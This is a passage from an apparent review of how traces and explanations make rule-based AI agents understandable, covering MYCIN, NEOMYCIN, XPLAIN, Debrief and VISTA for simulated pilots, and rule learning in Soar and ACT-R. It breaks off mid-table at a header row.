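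Clancey found that the steps missing from a rule were mostly missing from the expert's own reasoning too. Physicians often could not say why a rule they followed was correct, or came up with reasons so slowly and tentatively that they were clearly not reporting steps they normally took. A reason can also be useful without being true. Medical students remembered that low glucose in the spinal fluid points to bacterial meningitis by thinking of bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists had discredited this account, but it still helped students recall the rule.

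The gap therefore does not make the trace unfaithful. Chelation helps to explain why the rule is a good one, but MYCIN did not reason about chelation when it withheld the drug. A faithful trace has to leave out reasons the program did not act on, and one that included chelation would have reported a step that never took place.

### Structural, strategic and support knowledge

Clancey sorted what was missing from MYCIN's rules into three kinds of knowledge. His main example is a rule about steroids. If a patient has bacterial meningitis, the evidence about its cause is only circumstantial, and the patient is taking corticosteroids, the rule supports E. coli (0.4), Klebsiella (0.2) and Pseudomonas (0.1) as possible causes.

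| Kind of knowledge | What it covers | For the steroids rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The order in which to pursue goals and possible diagnoses | Look for factors that broaden the range of diagnoses to consider. |
| Structural | The categories that connect a general strategy to particular rules | Steroid use is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences, and the three bacteria are among the unusual causes of meningitis. |
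| Support | The facts that justify the rule | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. |

MYCIN has no separate place for any of these. Some of the strategy is written as conditions that look like medical evidence. For example, MYCIN's rule on alcoholism has five conditions: the infection is meningitis, the evidence is circumstantial, the meningitis is bacterial, the patient is over 17, and the patient is an alcoholic. The first three set the context and control the order in which MYCIN pursues its goals. The age condition keeps MYCIN from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic. Only the fifth is evidence about which organism caused the infection, yet a printout shows all five in the same format. Clancey found that the vast majority of rules had only one condition left after he removed those that set the context or screened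 out needless questions.

Some of the order had no rationale. MYCIN tried the rules for a given goal in numerical order, and the numbers depended on when someone had entered the rules. As a result, it often asked about one thing before another because one rule was older.

### What GUIDON could not teach

Clancey ran into these gaps while building GUIDON, a program meant to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. Experts had supplied the rules, and MYCIN gave good advice and could already explain its reasoning, but it contained no account of why a rule's conditions led to its conclusion. GUIDON therefore could not tell a student why a rule was right. It also could not teach an approach to diagnosis, because the approach was implicit in the order of the conditions, and MYCIN had no plan for choosing among individual rules and tried every one that might apply. A student could follow each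 step of a consultation without learning how to begin the next case.

Programmers and physicians also had trouble with the rules. Clancey (1982) reports in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* that people who had not written the rule set found it hard to modify. One rule divides the protein level in spinal fluid into five ranges, with cut-offs at 41, 100, 200 and 300, and assigns a different set of weights to each. An expert could sum up the rule by saying that low protein suggests a virus, and high protein suggests bacteria, a fungus or tuberculosis. A newcomer who saw only the numbers would not have known which were safe to change.

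Clancey closely analyzed one rule base and drew on his experience of building a tutor on it, but he gave no figures on how much students learned. This evidence is enough to show that the rules omit their reasons, since anyone can check the tetracycline rule. How much the omission hurts is less certain and must depend on who is asking, because a specialist who already knows how tetracycline affects teeth needs only the rule.

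### Two repairs and their price

NEOMYCIN, which Clancey and Reed Letsinger developed from MYCIN, makes the strategy explicit. MYCIN already had some rules about the use of other rules. For a pelvic abscess, one of them put rules that mention Enterobacteriaceae before rules that mention certain other bacteria, but it left out the general principle, which is to consider common causes first. NEOMYCIN's strategy rules state such principles without reference to any disease. One rule, for use after the common causes, is to pursue any unusual causes. When the current hypothesis is bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looks up the bacteria that its disease taxonomy labels as unusual causes and investigates each in turn. A trace can include the principle because NEOMYCIN has applied it.

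To recover the strategy, the developers spent many hours, by Clancey's account, working out with the original rule writers what each condition was for. Even then, NEOMYCIN's preference for diagnoses on the same level of the taxonomy over more specific ones remained implicit in the order of its strategy rules. Making that order explicit would take further rules, which would need an order of their own. Clancey later noticed that spelling out the reasons for a rule could also cause problems when the program ran. One strategy rule was to ask a general question before a specific one. The developers could replace it with the conditions that justify it, such as being in a hurry when the specific finding is rare. But the program would then need information about how rare each finding is and whether the doctor is in a hurry, and it might fail to apply the rule when it would have helped.

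NEOMYCIN's strategy rules do not explain why tetracycline is bad for children. Clancey also wrote a small program that linked MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis to the usual course of an infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the alcoholism rule, it explained that organisms from the mouth and throat can reach an alcoholic's lungs, and that alcoholics have weakened defences. The reader had to supply the other steps. Rewriting the rules in causal terms was less promising, because a doctor usually cannot confirm the causal steps one by one and often infers them only after making the diagnosis. The reasons therefore had to be kept alongside the rules, with some duplication.

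William Swartout took a more radical approach in XPLAIN, which he described in 1983. Programs usually lack justifications because programmers use them while writing the code but don't include them in it, so Swartout had XPLAIN write the program. XPLAIN starts with a model of the field, containing facts and causal links, and a set of general principles about what to do. It refines an abstract goal step by step into an advice program and records the refinement. Swartout used it to rebuild large parts of an existing program that advised on doses of digitalis, a heart drug. If a doctor asks why the new program needs the patient's calcium level, it can explain that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart more prone to a dangerous rhythm, so a patient with high calcium should get less of the drug.

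This rationale is as faithful as a trace, because it records how the code came about. But the builders must supply the causal model, the principles and the automatic programmer before the system can give any advice, and they need a field that people understand well enough to model. According to Clancey, most of MYCIN's causal rules concern complications that are hard to express as physiological processes, and the physicians themselves could not justify many of their rules. XPLAIN could not have derived those rules from knowledge that nobody had written down, but MYCIN's developers could enter them directly and test whether the advice improved.

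### Clancey's second thoughts

In 1983, Clancey treated support knowledge as an objective record of why a rule is correct. Ten years later, he preferred the term "design rationale". People can give any number of arguments for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances. In his view, a useful rationale records what was wrong with the previous version, given how people had used it, so that they can develop a better one. For the copilot's limit of 0.9, it might record that an earlier limit of 0.95 had caused trouble on certain simulated flights. (The example is invented.) The next programmer would then know what to test before changing the limit, though the note would not prove that 0.9 is right.

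He had changed his mind about meaning too. In the 1970s he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows". He now thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know". He wrote that whether a system is a "glass box" depends on how its design relates to the practices of the people who use it, not on the representation alone. A student needs to learn where a classification of diseases came from, who disagrees with it and when it misleads, and no list of such things is complete.

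The change of view is persuasive for choices such as a threshold or a classification, but it goes a little too far for causal claims. A doctor's circumstances don't affect whether tetracycline discolours children's teeth, only whether that is reason enough to withhold it. A good record would list the evidence for the causal claim separately from the trade-off that the rule's author had in mind.

### From MYCIN to Soar and ACT-R

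Most of what Clancey found in MYCIN applies to production rules in general, because it follows from their form. An if-then rule has conditions and actions, but no part that must contain a reason. The copilot's takeoff rule, like the rule on alcoholism, also mixes different kinds of conditions. The test for a state named "takeoff" restricts the rule to one phase of the flight, while the throttle test concerns the condition of the aircraft, and the trace does not distinguish them. Programmers can put the reasons in comments or design documents, and VISTA, a tool for displaying what agents are doing, uses such design knowledge. Soar itself does not use this knowledge, so the agent keeps working when the documents fall out of date.

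The finding about strategy applies less directly to Soar. Soar fires matching rules in parallel, so the order in which someone entered them doesn't affect what the agent considers. Its comparison rules and substates also let programmers show strategy in the trace, though programmers may not use them well. A rule that ranks takeoff above hovering is as specific as MYCIN's rule about the pelvic abscess, and the principle behind it may be just as hard to guess.

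Rules in ACT-R models of human behaviour need a different kind of rationale. The modeller claims that people think the way the rule describes, and supports the claim with evidence such as response times and errors. A rule that reproduces a child's typical arithmetic mistake can be excellent, even though it gives the wrong answer.

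## Whether people could use the traces of large agents

A doctor with a question for MYCIN had to read only the few rules relevant to it. An agent that acts continuously produces far more to read. One example is TacAir-Soar, a Soar agent that flies simulated military aircraft. It began in the early 1990s as a simulated fighter pilot. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) describes it as capable of most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. In a 1997 training exercise, it flew all the American fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break.

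Most of the people who needed to understand TacAir-Soar had not written it. Johnson mentions two groups. The first had to confirm that the simulated pilots behaved as human pilots would. This is hard to judge just by watching them, because a pilot's actions depend on how they interpret the situation and on goals that change from moment to moment. The second was trainees, who could learn from an expert's decisions if they knew the reasons for them.

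### Six thousand rule firings

Over 6,000 rules fire in a typical TacAir-Soar run. Someone who spent five seconds on each would need more than eight hours, not counting time to look up what the rules contain.

Johnson gives the figure to show that logging every firing would take more memory than his own method. His objection to using traces as explanations is that they contain too many details of the implementation and too little about the domain or the reasons for the system's design. He takes this judgement from earlier work on expert systems, including Clancey's, and did not test it by giving pilots a raw trace. It still seems plausible, because a pilot who wants to know why the agent fired a missile has no use for a line about a rule that copied a bearing from one part of working memory to another.

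Soar's trace levels only partly solve this problem. The default level hides the 6,000 firings, but it also hides what the pilot was asking about, the conditions that led to each operator. He needs the few facts that mattered to one decision, whichever level they come from, and a setting that applies to the whole trace cannot select them.

### How Debrief finds the reasons for a decision

Johnson built Debrief to pick them out. It runs inside TacAir-Soar, and people question it after the mission, much as a squadron would debrief a human pilot. In his example, a fighter is flying a patrol when an unidentified aircraft, a "bogey", appears on its radar. An E2C, an aircraft that scans the airspace for the fighters, confirms that the bogey is hostile. The fighter closes in, destroys it with a missile and resumes its patrol.

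The user first asks for a summary of the mission, and Debrief lists short first-person statements. The user then clicks on one, "I started using my weapons", and asks for an explanation. To answer, Debrief has to retrieve the situation from memory, make the decision again and identify which parts of the situation the decision depended on.

A developer has to specify in advance which parts of working memory are relevant to explanations and which operators people may want to ask about. Whenever the agent applies one of those operators during the mission, Debrief records the event and every value that has changed since the last recorded event. It stores these changes as learned rules, several hundred in a typical run, and later uses them to rebuild the state of working memory at the time of the event being explained.

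Debrief then replays the decision. It copies the rebuilt state into a substate with no connection to the flight simulator, so the replay can't move the aircraft, and lets TacAir-Soar's own rules run. If they select the operator for using weapons, the replay has reproduced the decision. If they select a different action first, the replay stops and Debrief records the alternative. The replay can fail to reproduce the decision because Debrief saves the state only after the agent has selected the operator, and by then the operator may have changed something its selection depended on. In that case, Debrief also recalls the state just before that one and looks for a mixture of the two states in which the agent would make the same choice.

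When the replay succeeds, Soar automatically compiles it into a learned rule. For the weapons decision, the rule has these conditions:

- The bogey is the primary threat.
- The agent knows that the bogey is hostile.
- The rules of engagement allow an attack.
- The agent has contact with the bogey.
- The agent has chosen a path for the intercept.

Debrief removes implementation details by using Soar's learning mechanism, which traces a result back to the facts in the original state that it depended on. The mechanism leaves out the steps between those facts and the decision, including the names of the rules that fired.

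Debrief can't read the learned rule, just as it can't read the pilot's other rules, even though the learned rule seems to answer the user's question. So it removes one attribute of the situation at a time and checks again whether the agent would use its weapons. If the attribute made no difference, the learned rule still matches and gives the answer at once. If it did matter, the rule no longer matches, Soar reaches an impasse, and Debrief runs another replay, in which the agent selects something else. Debrief then counts the attribute as significant. When a significant attribute is an object with attributes of its own, such as the bogey, Debrief tests those in the same way.

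Debrief needed seven replays of altered situations to explain the weapons decision, two to establish that the bogey mattered and five to find out which facts about it did. Without the learned rule, it would have needed a replay for every attribute it removed, and most of those replays would have found nothing relevant. Debrief can also reuse the learned rules, so if the agent uses its weapons again for the same reasons, Debrief can explain the second decision with few replays or none.

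When Debrief removes a fact from an agent's memory, the agent often selects an operator that puts it back, and Debrief has to distinguish this from a new decision. The altered situation may also make so little sense that the agent reaches an impasse. Impasses are a normal part of Soar's reasoning, so Debrief has to distinguish the ordinary ones from those caused by the removal.

The finished explanation lists the significant facts and an action the agent might have taken if the situation had been slightly different, which in this case was to fly towards the bogey and close the distance. The user can then ask about one of the facts. If the fact is a belief, Debrief searches back to when the agent first held it and finds the operator that produced it. When the user asks why the rules of engagement allowed an attack, the reply is that the bogey was hostile, that the agent had identified it electronically,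 and that the E2C had confirmed the identification.

Debrief addresses Johnson's complaint about detail much better than his complaint about missing reasons. It can establish that the E2C's confirmation mattered, but it can't explain why a fighter should wait for a second aircraft to confirm what its own instruments show. TacAir-Soar's rules don't contain that rationale, just as MYCIN's didn't contain the chemistry of tetracycline, so replaying can't reveal it.

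### What the Navy pilots made of it

Debrief has over 1,700 rules, and a session typically adds between 500 and 1,000 learned rules. With these, it can describe or explain 66 types of event in engagements between one fighter and one or two opponents. So making one large program understandable, in one kind of air combat, took another large program. A user who doubts the explanation would have to examine Debrief's rules as well as the pilot's, although the replays run on the rules that made the original decision.

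Fighter pilots from the US Naval Reserve tried the system while it was still in development. According to Johnson, they found the explanations extremely helpful for checking the agent's performance and building confidence in it. The pilots often wanted to question statements Debrief had made in its explanations, so Johnson added the questions about beliefs. Debrief's English was its weakest point, with a vocabulary of 259 words and phrases, but the pilots didn't much mind because they wanted to know how the agent was thinking.

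This evidence is encouraging but informal. Johnson doesn't say how many pilots were involved or compare the explanations with a trace or with watching the flight alone. He also doesn't report whether the explanations helped anyone find a mistake, which matters because confidence is useful only if it rises for good agents and falls for bad ones. Debrief's weakness with absent conditions could matter here too, since a pilot checking an attack may want to know whether it depended on there being no friendly aircraft near the target.

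### Soldiers who seem to ignore their orders

*An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior* (van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso, 2004) describes the same problem outside Soar, in Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army officers. The player commands about 120 soldiers in an infantry company, and the game's AI controls them along with up to 80 civilians and enemy fighters. Commercial game developers wrote the AI as a hierarchy of named tasks. Each task has conditions for starting, succeeding and giving up, and a C++ function that carries it out.

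Suppose the player orders a platoon to clear a building. The AI splits the order into securing the perimeter and assaulting the building, and splits the platoon to match. It divides the assault by floor and then by room, and assigns a team of four soldiers to each room. The AI tells individual soldiers where to stand only at the lowest level. Meanwhile, a second, faster part of the AI makes soldiers take cover or return fire.

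A soldier crouching in a doorway may therefore be there because of the player's order, four levels up, or because someone has just shot at him. The player cannot easily tell which, and during a mission he sees the battle only from the commander's position, which may be some distance away. Van Lent and colleagues warn that players may come to feel that their orders have no real effect, or may blame the AI for their own failure. More generally, they say that the link between an order and the resulting behaviour can become less obvious as the AI becomes more sophisticated. This problem arose without neural networks, in a system whose tasks had plain names such as "clear-room".

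Their remedy, which they called Explainable AI, works during the review after a mission. The player can replay the battle from above and from any angle. The system uses a set of rules to find key events in the log and marks them on a timeline, where a cluster of marks suggests a moment worth looking at. The player can also click on any soldier and choose from a menu of questions about what his platoon is doing. Like Debrief, the system selects from the log so that people don't have to read it themselves.

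An explanation can also expose things that behaviour hides. The AI mostly followed Army doctrine in dividing up tasks but departed from it in places, partly because the experts could not agree on how to interpret it. These departures did not show in how the soldiers moved, but van Lent and colleagues note that they affected the explanations, because a soldier who explains his task also reveals how the AI divided it up.

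*Design Recommendations to Support Automated Explanation and Tutoring*, from later work at the same institute, adds that an explanation system needs the models that generate the behaviour, not just a recording of who moved where. Without those models, it cannot answer questions about how and why, which are sometimes the most useful ones.

### What users ask

A complete record can still leave people's questions unanswered. *Explaining Agent Behavior* (Taylor, Knudsen and Holt, 2006) took a list of question types from earlier research on how people ask and answer questions, and applied it to simulated pilots. The first two columns below follow that list, and the third compares it with what a detailed Soar trace contains.

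| Type of question | Example | What a trace offers |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Why did you fire your missile? | The rules and operators that led to the shot, mixed in with everything else that happened. |
| Purpose | What is the goal of getting into missile range for? | The goal above it, but not why the one serves the other. |
| Enablement | How were you able to fire? | The name of a rule, whose conditions the reader has to look up. |
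| Something that did not happen | Why didn't you fire? | Often no line at all. |
| Missing detail | Where is the enemy aircraft? | A value in working memory. |
| Quantity | How many missiles do you have? | A value in working memory. |
| Property | What is the range of the missile? | The answer, if the agent happens to have stored it. |

Traces are most useful for answering simple factual questions, which people could also answer from a good display. Taylor and colleagues conclude that trace data are essential but clearly not enough.

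The questions in such lists are not all guesses. Marios Avraamides and Frank Ritter had collected questions from people who were using an earlier version of the same display, and Taylor and colleagues added some types of explanation in response. Haynes, Cohen and Ritter (2009), in *Designs for explaining intelligent agents*, also began from a study of the questions that users ask of an intelligent system. Their designs provide for three sorts of explanation, which they call ontological, mechanistic and operational. Roughly, these cover what the parts of the system are, how they produce its behaviour, and how a person can operate it. A symbolic trace mostly serves the second. A newcomer to TacAir-Soar might first need the other two, beginning with what a "launch acceptability region" is. (It is the region from which a missile has an acceptable chance of reaching its target.)

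### VISTA's second agent

Taylor and colleagues worked at Soar Technology, a company that builds agents in Soar, yet they write that the behaviour of simulated forces is "inscrutable to non-developer users", and that this makes the agents more expensive to build and use. They say complex systems tend either to show little about what they are doing or to show everything in the system's own terms, which makes them even harder to deal with. A raw Soar trace is a fair example of the second.

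They extended VISTA, their display toolkit, so that users could ask it questions. It draws on five sources of knowledge:

- the agent's behaviour trace;
- the rationale behind the agent's design;
- background knowledge of the domain, such as which weapons are air-to-air missiles;
- a description of what is on the user's screen;
- knowledge of how to put together and present an explanation.

Only the first comes from the running agent. People have to prepare most of the rest for each application.

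VISTA's panel for TacAir-Soar has a radar picture on one side and text on the other. Clicking on an enemy aircraft brings up questions about its altitude or bearing and links to the goals that involve it. Clicking on one of the agent's goals shows what made the agent adopt it, what it is for, which alternatives the agent might have pursued and why it is not pursuing them. VISTA offers only present-tense questions that make sense at that moment, but a user can move back and forth through a recorded mission and ask questions at any point.

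Debrief was built into the pilot agent whose behaviour it explained. According to Taylor and colleagues, this gave it direct access to the agent's reasoning, but it also tied the method closely to one agent and slowed that agent down. VISTA instead uses a second agent, which observes the first from outside and reconstructs the reasons for its behaviour, so the method also works with agents that are not written in Soar. They acknowledge the drawback that the explaining agent lacks direct access to the reasoning of the agent it observes.

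That step matters for faithfulness. If the design information lists three conditions for starting an intercept, but a programmer has since deleted one from the rules, VISTA could cite a condition that the agent never tested. Debrief would not make this mistake, because removing that fact would leave the replayed decision unchanged. However, VISTA can include the designers' reasons, which Debrief cannot access. Neither system both tests what caused a decision and explains why those causes should matter.

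### Right actions for the wrong reasons

Taylor and colleagues also tested whether explanations help people check an agent's behaviour. The usual method at the time was face validation, in which a tester watches the agent on a map and compares what it does with a written specification. The researchers recruited six software testers and six "knowledge engineers", who program such agents. Half of each group used the full VISTA panel, and the other half used a reduced version that resembled an ordinary simulator display.

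All twelve first studied a description of how a TacAir-Soar pilot should intercept an enemy aircraft. They then watched three recorded missions, in random order, and answered questions about whether the agent had behaved correctly. In one mission the agent made no mistakes, in another it chose the wrong missile, and in the third it began the intercept earlier than its rules of engagement allowed.

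Both groups did well, and when a bad decision led to visibly bad flying, most people caught it with either display. The full panel helped when the error was less visible. Its users were better at describing what the agent had been thinking, more accurate about times and distances, and more consistent from one mission to the next. Sometimes the agent did the right or nearly right thing for the wrong reason, and these errors were very hard, sometimes impossible, to notice from its behaviour.

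The best practical argument for a readable record is that it can expose a faulty rule before the fault affects behavior. Suppose that a pilot agent should attack only when an aircraft is both in range and confirmed as hostile, but a faulty rule tests only for range. On any mission where the confirmation arrives before the aircraft is in range, the faulty agent flies exactly as a correct one would. Someone who reads its reasons may still notice that the confirmation is not among them. Someone watching only the map would not see the fault until an aircraft came into range before it was confirmed as hostile.

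The study is too small to show how much the panel helped. Only three people from each profession used each display, and Taylor and colleagues report the results in words, without scores. Even if all six users of the full panel had spotted an error that only three of the other six spotted, a split that favourable to the panel would occur by chance about one time in eleven. The researchers also wanted air combat experts, who might have benefited most from the explanations, but none were available. The testers did about as well as the engineers, probably because the task was simple and everyone had just read a description of the correct behaviour. People usually don't have such a description when they meet an unfamiliar agent.

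Besides explanations, the full display showed the enemy's range and bearing and the mission's milestones, which the reduced display left out. Its users may have been more accurate about distances because the distance was on the screen. Their better descriptions of the agent's thinking are harder to explain this way, since the reduced display showed none of the agent's goals.

No one in the study worked from a raw trace, either. The study compared a purpose-built explanation with the agent's outward behaviour, so we can't tell from it how much of the benefit an ordinary Soar log would have provided. Developers probably get the most from such logs, because they already know what the rules are for. *Self-Explaining Cognitive Agents*, citing Haynes and colleagues, reports that MYCIN's answers to WHY and HOW were likewise useful mainly to the developers debugging it.

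## Whether the rules stay readable when the system learns

Developers lose their advantage in reading raw logs when the agent learns its own rules, as a Soar agent can whenever it has to work through an impasse. Anyone can print a learned rule, and it has the same format as a hand-written one, but no person chose its conditions.

### From an impasse to a new rule

Suppose the copilot has two candidate operators, takeoff and hover, and no rule that ranks them. Soar reaches an impasse and opens a substate, in which two further rules apply. (Both are fictitious.)

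> Rule A: If the pilot has agreed to depart and the wind is below 20 knots, note in the substate that the flight is ready.
>
> Rule B: If the substate contains the note "ready", and takeoff and hover are both candidates in the state above, rank takeoff above hover.

Rule B's preference belongs to the state above, where it settles the choice and ends the impasse. Soar calls such a contribution a result, and with learning switched on, every result leads to a new rule. Soar's *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, the manual's chapter on the subject, describes how Soar works backwards from the result. In this case:

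1. Soar finds the rule that created the result, which is Rule B, and looks up what its conditions matched.
2. The two candidates belong to the state above, so they become conditions of the new rule.
3. The note "ready" existed only in the substate, so Soar goes back to the rule that wrote it, Rule A, and looks up what that rule matched.
4. The pilot's agreement and the wind speed belong to the state above, so they become conditions too, and there is nothing left to trace.
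5. Soar puts variables in place of particular items wherever the original rules allow it, and adds the new rule to the agent at once.

The result is Rule C: if takeoff and hover are both candidates, the pilot has agreed to depart, and the wind is below 20 knots, rank takeoff above hover. A simplified trace of two flights shows the difference this makes (the sign > marks a preference for one operator over another):

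```
First flight
  1: ==>S: S2 (operator tie)
     Firing rule-A
     => (S2 ^ready yes)
     Firing rule-B
     => (S1 ^operator O1 > O2)
     Learning rule-C
  2: O: O1 (takeoff)

Next flight
     Firing rule-C
     => (S1 ^operator O1 > O2)
  1: O: O1 (takeoff)
```

The second trace is as faithful as the first, because Rule C did cause the preference and a wind of 25 knots would have prevented it. But the trace no longer includes the substate or the idea that the flight was "ready". Laird describes this kind of learning as turning deliberate, sequential reasoning into parallel rule firings, so the trace loses the sequence that a reader could follow.

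A reader could guess the two missing steps, but in some real agents, according to the manual, one learned rule replaces hundreds of rule firings. Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell (1992) studied the effect in Dispatcher-Soar, an agent that queries a database to find ways to get messages to the right people in an organisation. The agent took 3,143 decision cycles to solve its first problem and learned 556 rules while doing so. If it met the same problem again, it would need four cycles.

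Whole parts of the program also stopped running. Dispatcher-Soar had 20 problem spaces, each a set of operators for one kind of subproblem. One of them, table-list-text, ran during the first problem, produced one learned rule, and never ran again. Another, pathfinder, stopped running during problem 164. Someone who started reading at the log of problem 200 would have found no sign of either, although the agent still contained the hand-written rules for both.

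Learned rules therefore resemble the tetracycline rule that puzzled Clancey, because they leave out the steps between the conditions and the conclusion. Soar agents have an advantage over MYCIN because they once carried out those steps themselves. The manual calls a learned rule correct if an agent prevented from using it would reopen the substate, reason as before and reach the same result. A developer can thus remove Rule C and watch the agent work out the preference again. This recovers the agent's steps but not the reason for the 20-knot limit, because that reason was never in the agent.

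### 1,263 rules or eight

Over the years, Soar's developers have changed how far a learned rule generalises. The manual's example is an agent that does column arithmetic. In version 9.4 of Soar it learned 1,263 rules, and in version 9.6 the same agent learned eight. The manual prints one rule of each kind, both for subtraction. The older one amounts to this:

> If the agent is processing a column with 0 on top and 7 below; the top digit of the next column has changed from 0 to 9; the top digit of the column after that has changed from 5 to 4; and the stored facts include 0 + 10 = 10, 10 − 1 = 9, 5 − 1 = 4 and 10 − 7 = 3; then write 3 under the current column.

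This is the units column of 500 − 7. The rule also covers 500 − 127, because it ignores the lower digits in the other columns, but the agent needs another rule for 500 − 8 and another for 600 − 7. The newer rule replaces the digits with relations between them:

> If the agent is processing a column whose top digit is smaller than its bottom digit; the next column's top digit is less than 1; the top digit of the column after that is at least 1; and the stored facts account for the changed digits in those two columns and give a value for the current top digit plus ten, minus the bottom digit; then write that value under the current column.

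One digit can be smaller than another in 45 ways, and the third column can hold any of nine digits, so the newer rule covers 405 combinations. The old method would have needed a separate rule for each.

Whether this makes the agent easier to read depends on what the reader wants to know. The older rule is better for explaining one sum, because anyone who can subtract can check it at a glance. The newer rule is slightly longer, with 37 conditions against 33, and instead of digits it has variables with names that Soar generated, such as d4 and o3. The attribute names, such as "subtraction-facts", still come from the programmer, but neither rule contains the word "borrow", so a reader has to recognise the procedure. Eight rules are still far better than 1,263 for understanding how the agent subtracts, since hardly anyone would read all 1,263, and someone who did would still have to work out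 what they had in common.

The two methods differ in what Soar records while the agent works in the substate. The old method kept only the values that the rules had matched. Those values showed that the agent had used a 0 in the units column and a 0 in the tens column, but not what the rules had required of either. The old method replaced Soar's internal identifiers with variables and left every other value unchanged.

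The new method, explanation-based behaviour summarisation, which Laird credits to work by Assanie, also records the text of each rule that fired, including where it had variables, where it had fixed values, and what comparisons it made. It then works out which variables in different rules refer to the same thing. Two variables match if one rule created the item that the other tested, but having the same value is not enough. In the example, Soar can now determine that the zero in the units column only had to be smaller than the digit below it, whereas the zero in the tens column had to be less than 1. If any of the rules that fired required a particular value, such as "subtraction", that value stays in the learned rule.

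### What the "explain" and "visualize" commands recover

The new analysis produces more general rules. According to the Soar manual, however, it also makes it "far more difficult to understand how the learned rules were formed". Soar's developers added two commands to compensate.

If a user asks for it in advance, *explain* keeps a detailed record of each learning episode. The manual shows a rule with 14 conditions from an agent that moves blocks with a gripper. Roughly, when the agent wants to pick up a clear block and the gripper is raised, empty and above something else, the rule has it move the gripper above that block. The command lists by name the five rule firings that this rule replaces. For every condition in each firing, the user can see which earlier rule created the matching item and whether the item belonged to the state above, which determines whether it became a condition of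 the learned rule. The user can also view the actual values from that episode, such as block B3, in place of the variables.

The *visualize* command shows the same information in a graph, with a box for each rule that fired, arrows from the rules that created items to the rules that tested them, and matching colours for variables that refer to the same thing. According to the manual, these graphs are the quickest way to understand how a rule arose.

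Together the commands restore most of what the shorter trace leaves out, and they take it from a log instead of reconstructing it. However, their records cover only the occasion on which Soar learned the rule. If one of the listed rules was itself learned, the reader also has to open its record, which exists only if recording was on at the time. According to the manual, Soar's developers often let the command record everything because doing so adds little overhead.

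### Sound steps and a wrong rule

A learned rule can apply where the original reasoning would not have held, even if every step of that reasoning was sound. A reader who has studied the reasoning may therefore expect the rule to apply more narrowly than it does.

Suppose, in another fictitious example, that the copilot has to choose a landing pad. In a substate, one rule proposes each pad within range, a second ranks vacant pads above occupied ones, and a third sends the selected pad to the state above as the destination. Pad 1 is vacant and pad 2 is occupied, so the copilot rightly chooses pad 1. Soar then traces the result back from the third rule, which tested the selected operator, to the first, which proposed that operator because the pad was in range. The second rule only influenced the selection, and by default Soar does not trace rules that compare operators. The agent therefore learns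 to land on any pad in range, even if it is occupied.

The trace of that later flight would be faithful, since the copilot chose the pad only because it was in range. Someone reading the learned rule would find the fault only by noticing that a condition was missing.

Soar omits the comparison rules because, according to the manual, they were traditionally supposed only to speed up the search for an answer. The proposals and the test for success were supposed to guarantee that the answer was right. In practice, programmers also rely on comparisons for part of that guarantee. In another case from the manual, an operator is labelled "worst" so that the agent tries it only after everything else has failed, but the learned rule leaves out that the operator was a last resort.

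A setting called *add-osk*, for "operator selection knowledge", fixes this. With it on, Soar also traces back through the preferences that were needed to select the operator. These always include any that required or prohibited an operator, and include others only if they helped to narrow the choice. The copilot would then learn to land on a pad that is in range and vacant when another pad in range is occupied. This rule is safe but narrower than it needs to be. If the only pad in range were vacant, the copilot would have to reason again and learn a second rule. The setting is off by default because it slows the agent down and many designs do not need it.

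The manual lists several other ways to learn a rule that is too general or otherwise wrong:

- A rule in the substate may depend on something being absent there. Soar leaves that condition out, a weakness that also affected Debrief. A filter can reject all such rules, but in some agents it would prevent any learning.
- The reasoning may depend on a recalled fact. Soar cannot examine why its memory returned that fact and not another, so the learned rule may go on giving an answer that the memory no longer would.
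- The agent may conclude something because it has run out of operators to try. Exhaustion does not correspond to any item in the state above, and a programmer has to mark such cases by hand so that Soar does not learn from them.

Soar doesn't add a rule when chance or a learned numerical preference decided a step, because the same reasoning could have ended differently. For some of the other problems, it keeps statistics that show whether a rule is suspect. A reader can use them to see that a learned rule involved a test for absence, which is a useful warning but doesn't establish whether the rule is wrong.

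Rule learning as a whole is also off by default, even though the manual calls it a core capability of Soar. Developers can turn it on everywhere or only in chosen substates. With learning off, the trace keeps its substates and the agent's permanent rules remain the ones people wrote, which also makes the agent easier to verify. However, the agent has to repeat its reasoning every time it meets the same impasse. Turning learning on makes the agent faster but its trace somewhat less readable.

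### Production compilation in ACT-R

ACT-R learns rules in smaller steps. Its mechanism, production compilation, merges two rules that fired one after the other. Laird explains that the new rule leaves out whatever the first rule did only to set up the second, including any request for facts from memory.

In the addition model, the first two rules merge into one: if the goal is to add three and four, the sum is seven. The trace then shows one rule where it used to show a rule, a retrieval and another rule, so a reader can no longer tell that the answer once came from a stored fact. The merged rule is short and easy to read, but it covers only a single sum, like the rules of the older Soar. A model that practised all the sums from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9 could end up with a hundred such rules.

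A new rule starts with a low utility, so the model usually selects the original pair at first. Each time the model produces the same merged rule again, the rule's utility rises, until the model begins to select it over the pair. If the child recalls a classmate's mistake and the model compiles "three and four make eight", that single slip is therefore unlikely to become a habit. But if the slip recurs often enough, the rule could outlast the faulty memory that produced it, and the trace would not show where the rule came from.

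Soar can use a rule after learning it once. Laird reports that this is too fast for close models of human skill, so for that work his group had to modify Soar to learn a rule several times before using it, as ACT-R does. In this respect, ACT-R's traces are probably closer to how people learn.

### A hundred thousand learned rules

Robert Doorenbos of Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest experiments with learned rules. For *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems* (1995), he ran seven Soar agents on randomly generated problems until each had learned more than 100,000 rules. An earlier paper on the project, *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules*, describes one agent's 113,938 rules as the most any AI system had learned.

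An agent has to compare all its rules with the current situation, so Doorenbos wanted to know whether having so many would slow it down. With the standard matching method, the time per change to working memory rose in proportion to the number of rules. His improved method removed this growth in six of the seven agents and reduced it in the other. With 100,000 rules, it was about a hundred times faster than the standard method. One agent learned over a million rules without slowing down noticeably.

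The experiments did not test whether people could understand the rules, but the thesis gives one relevant measure, the average number of conditions per rule before and after learning. Nearly all the rules in the later average were learned ones.

| Agent | Task | Rules at the start | Learned rules | Conditions per rule at the start | Conditions per rule after learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
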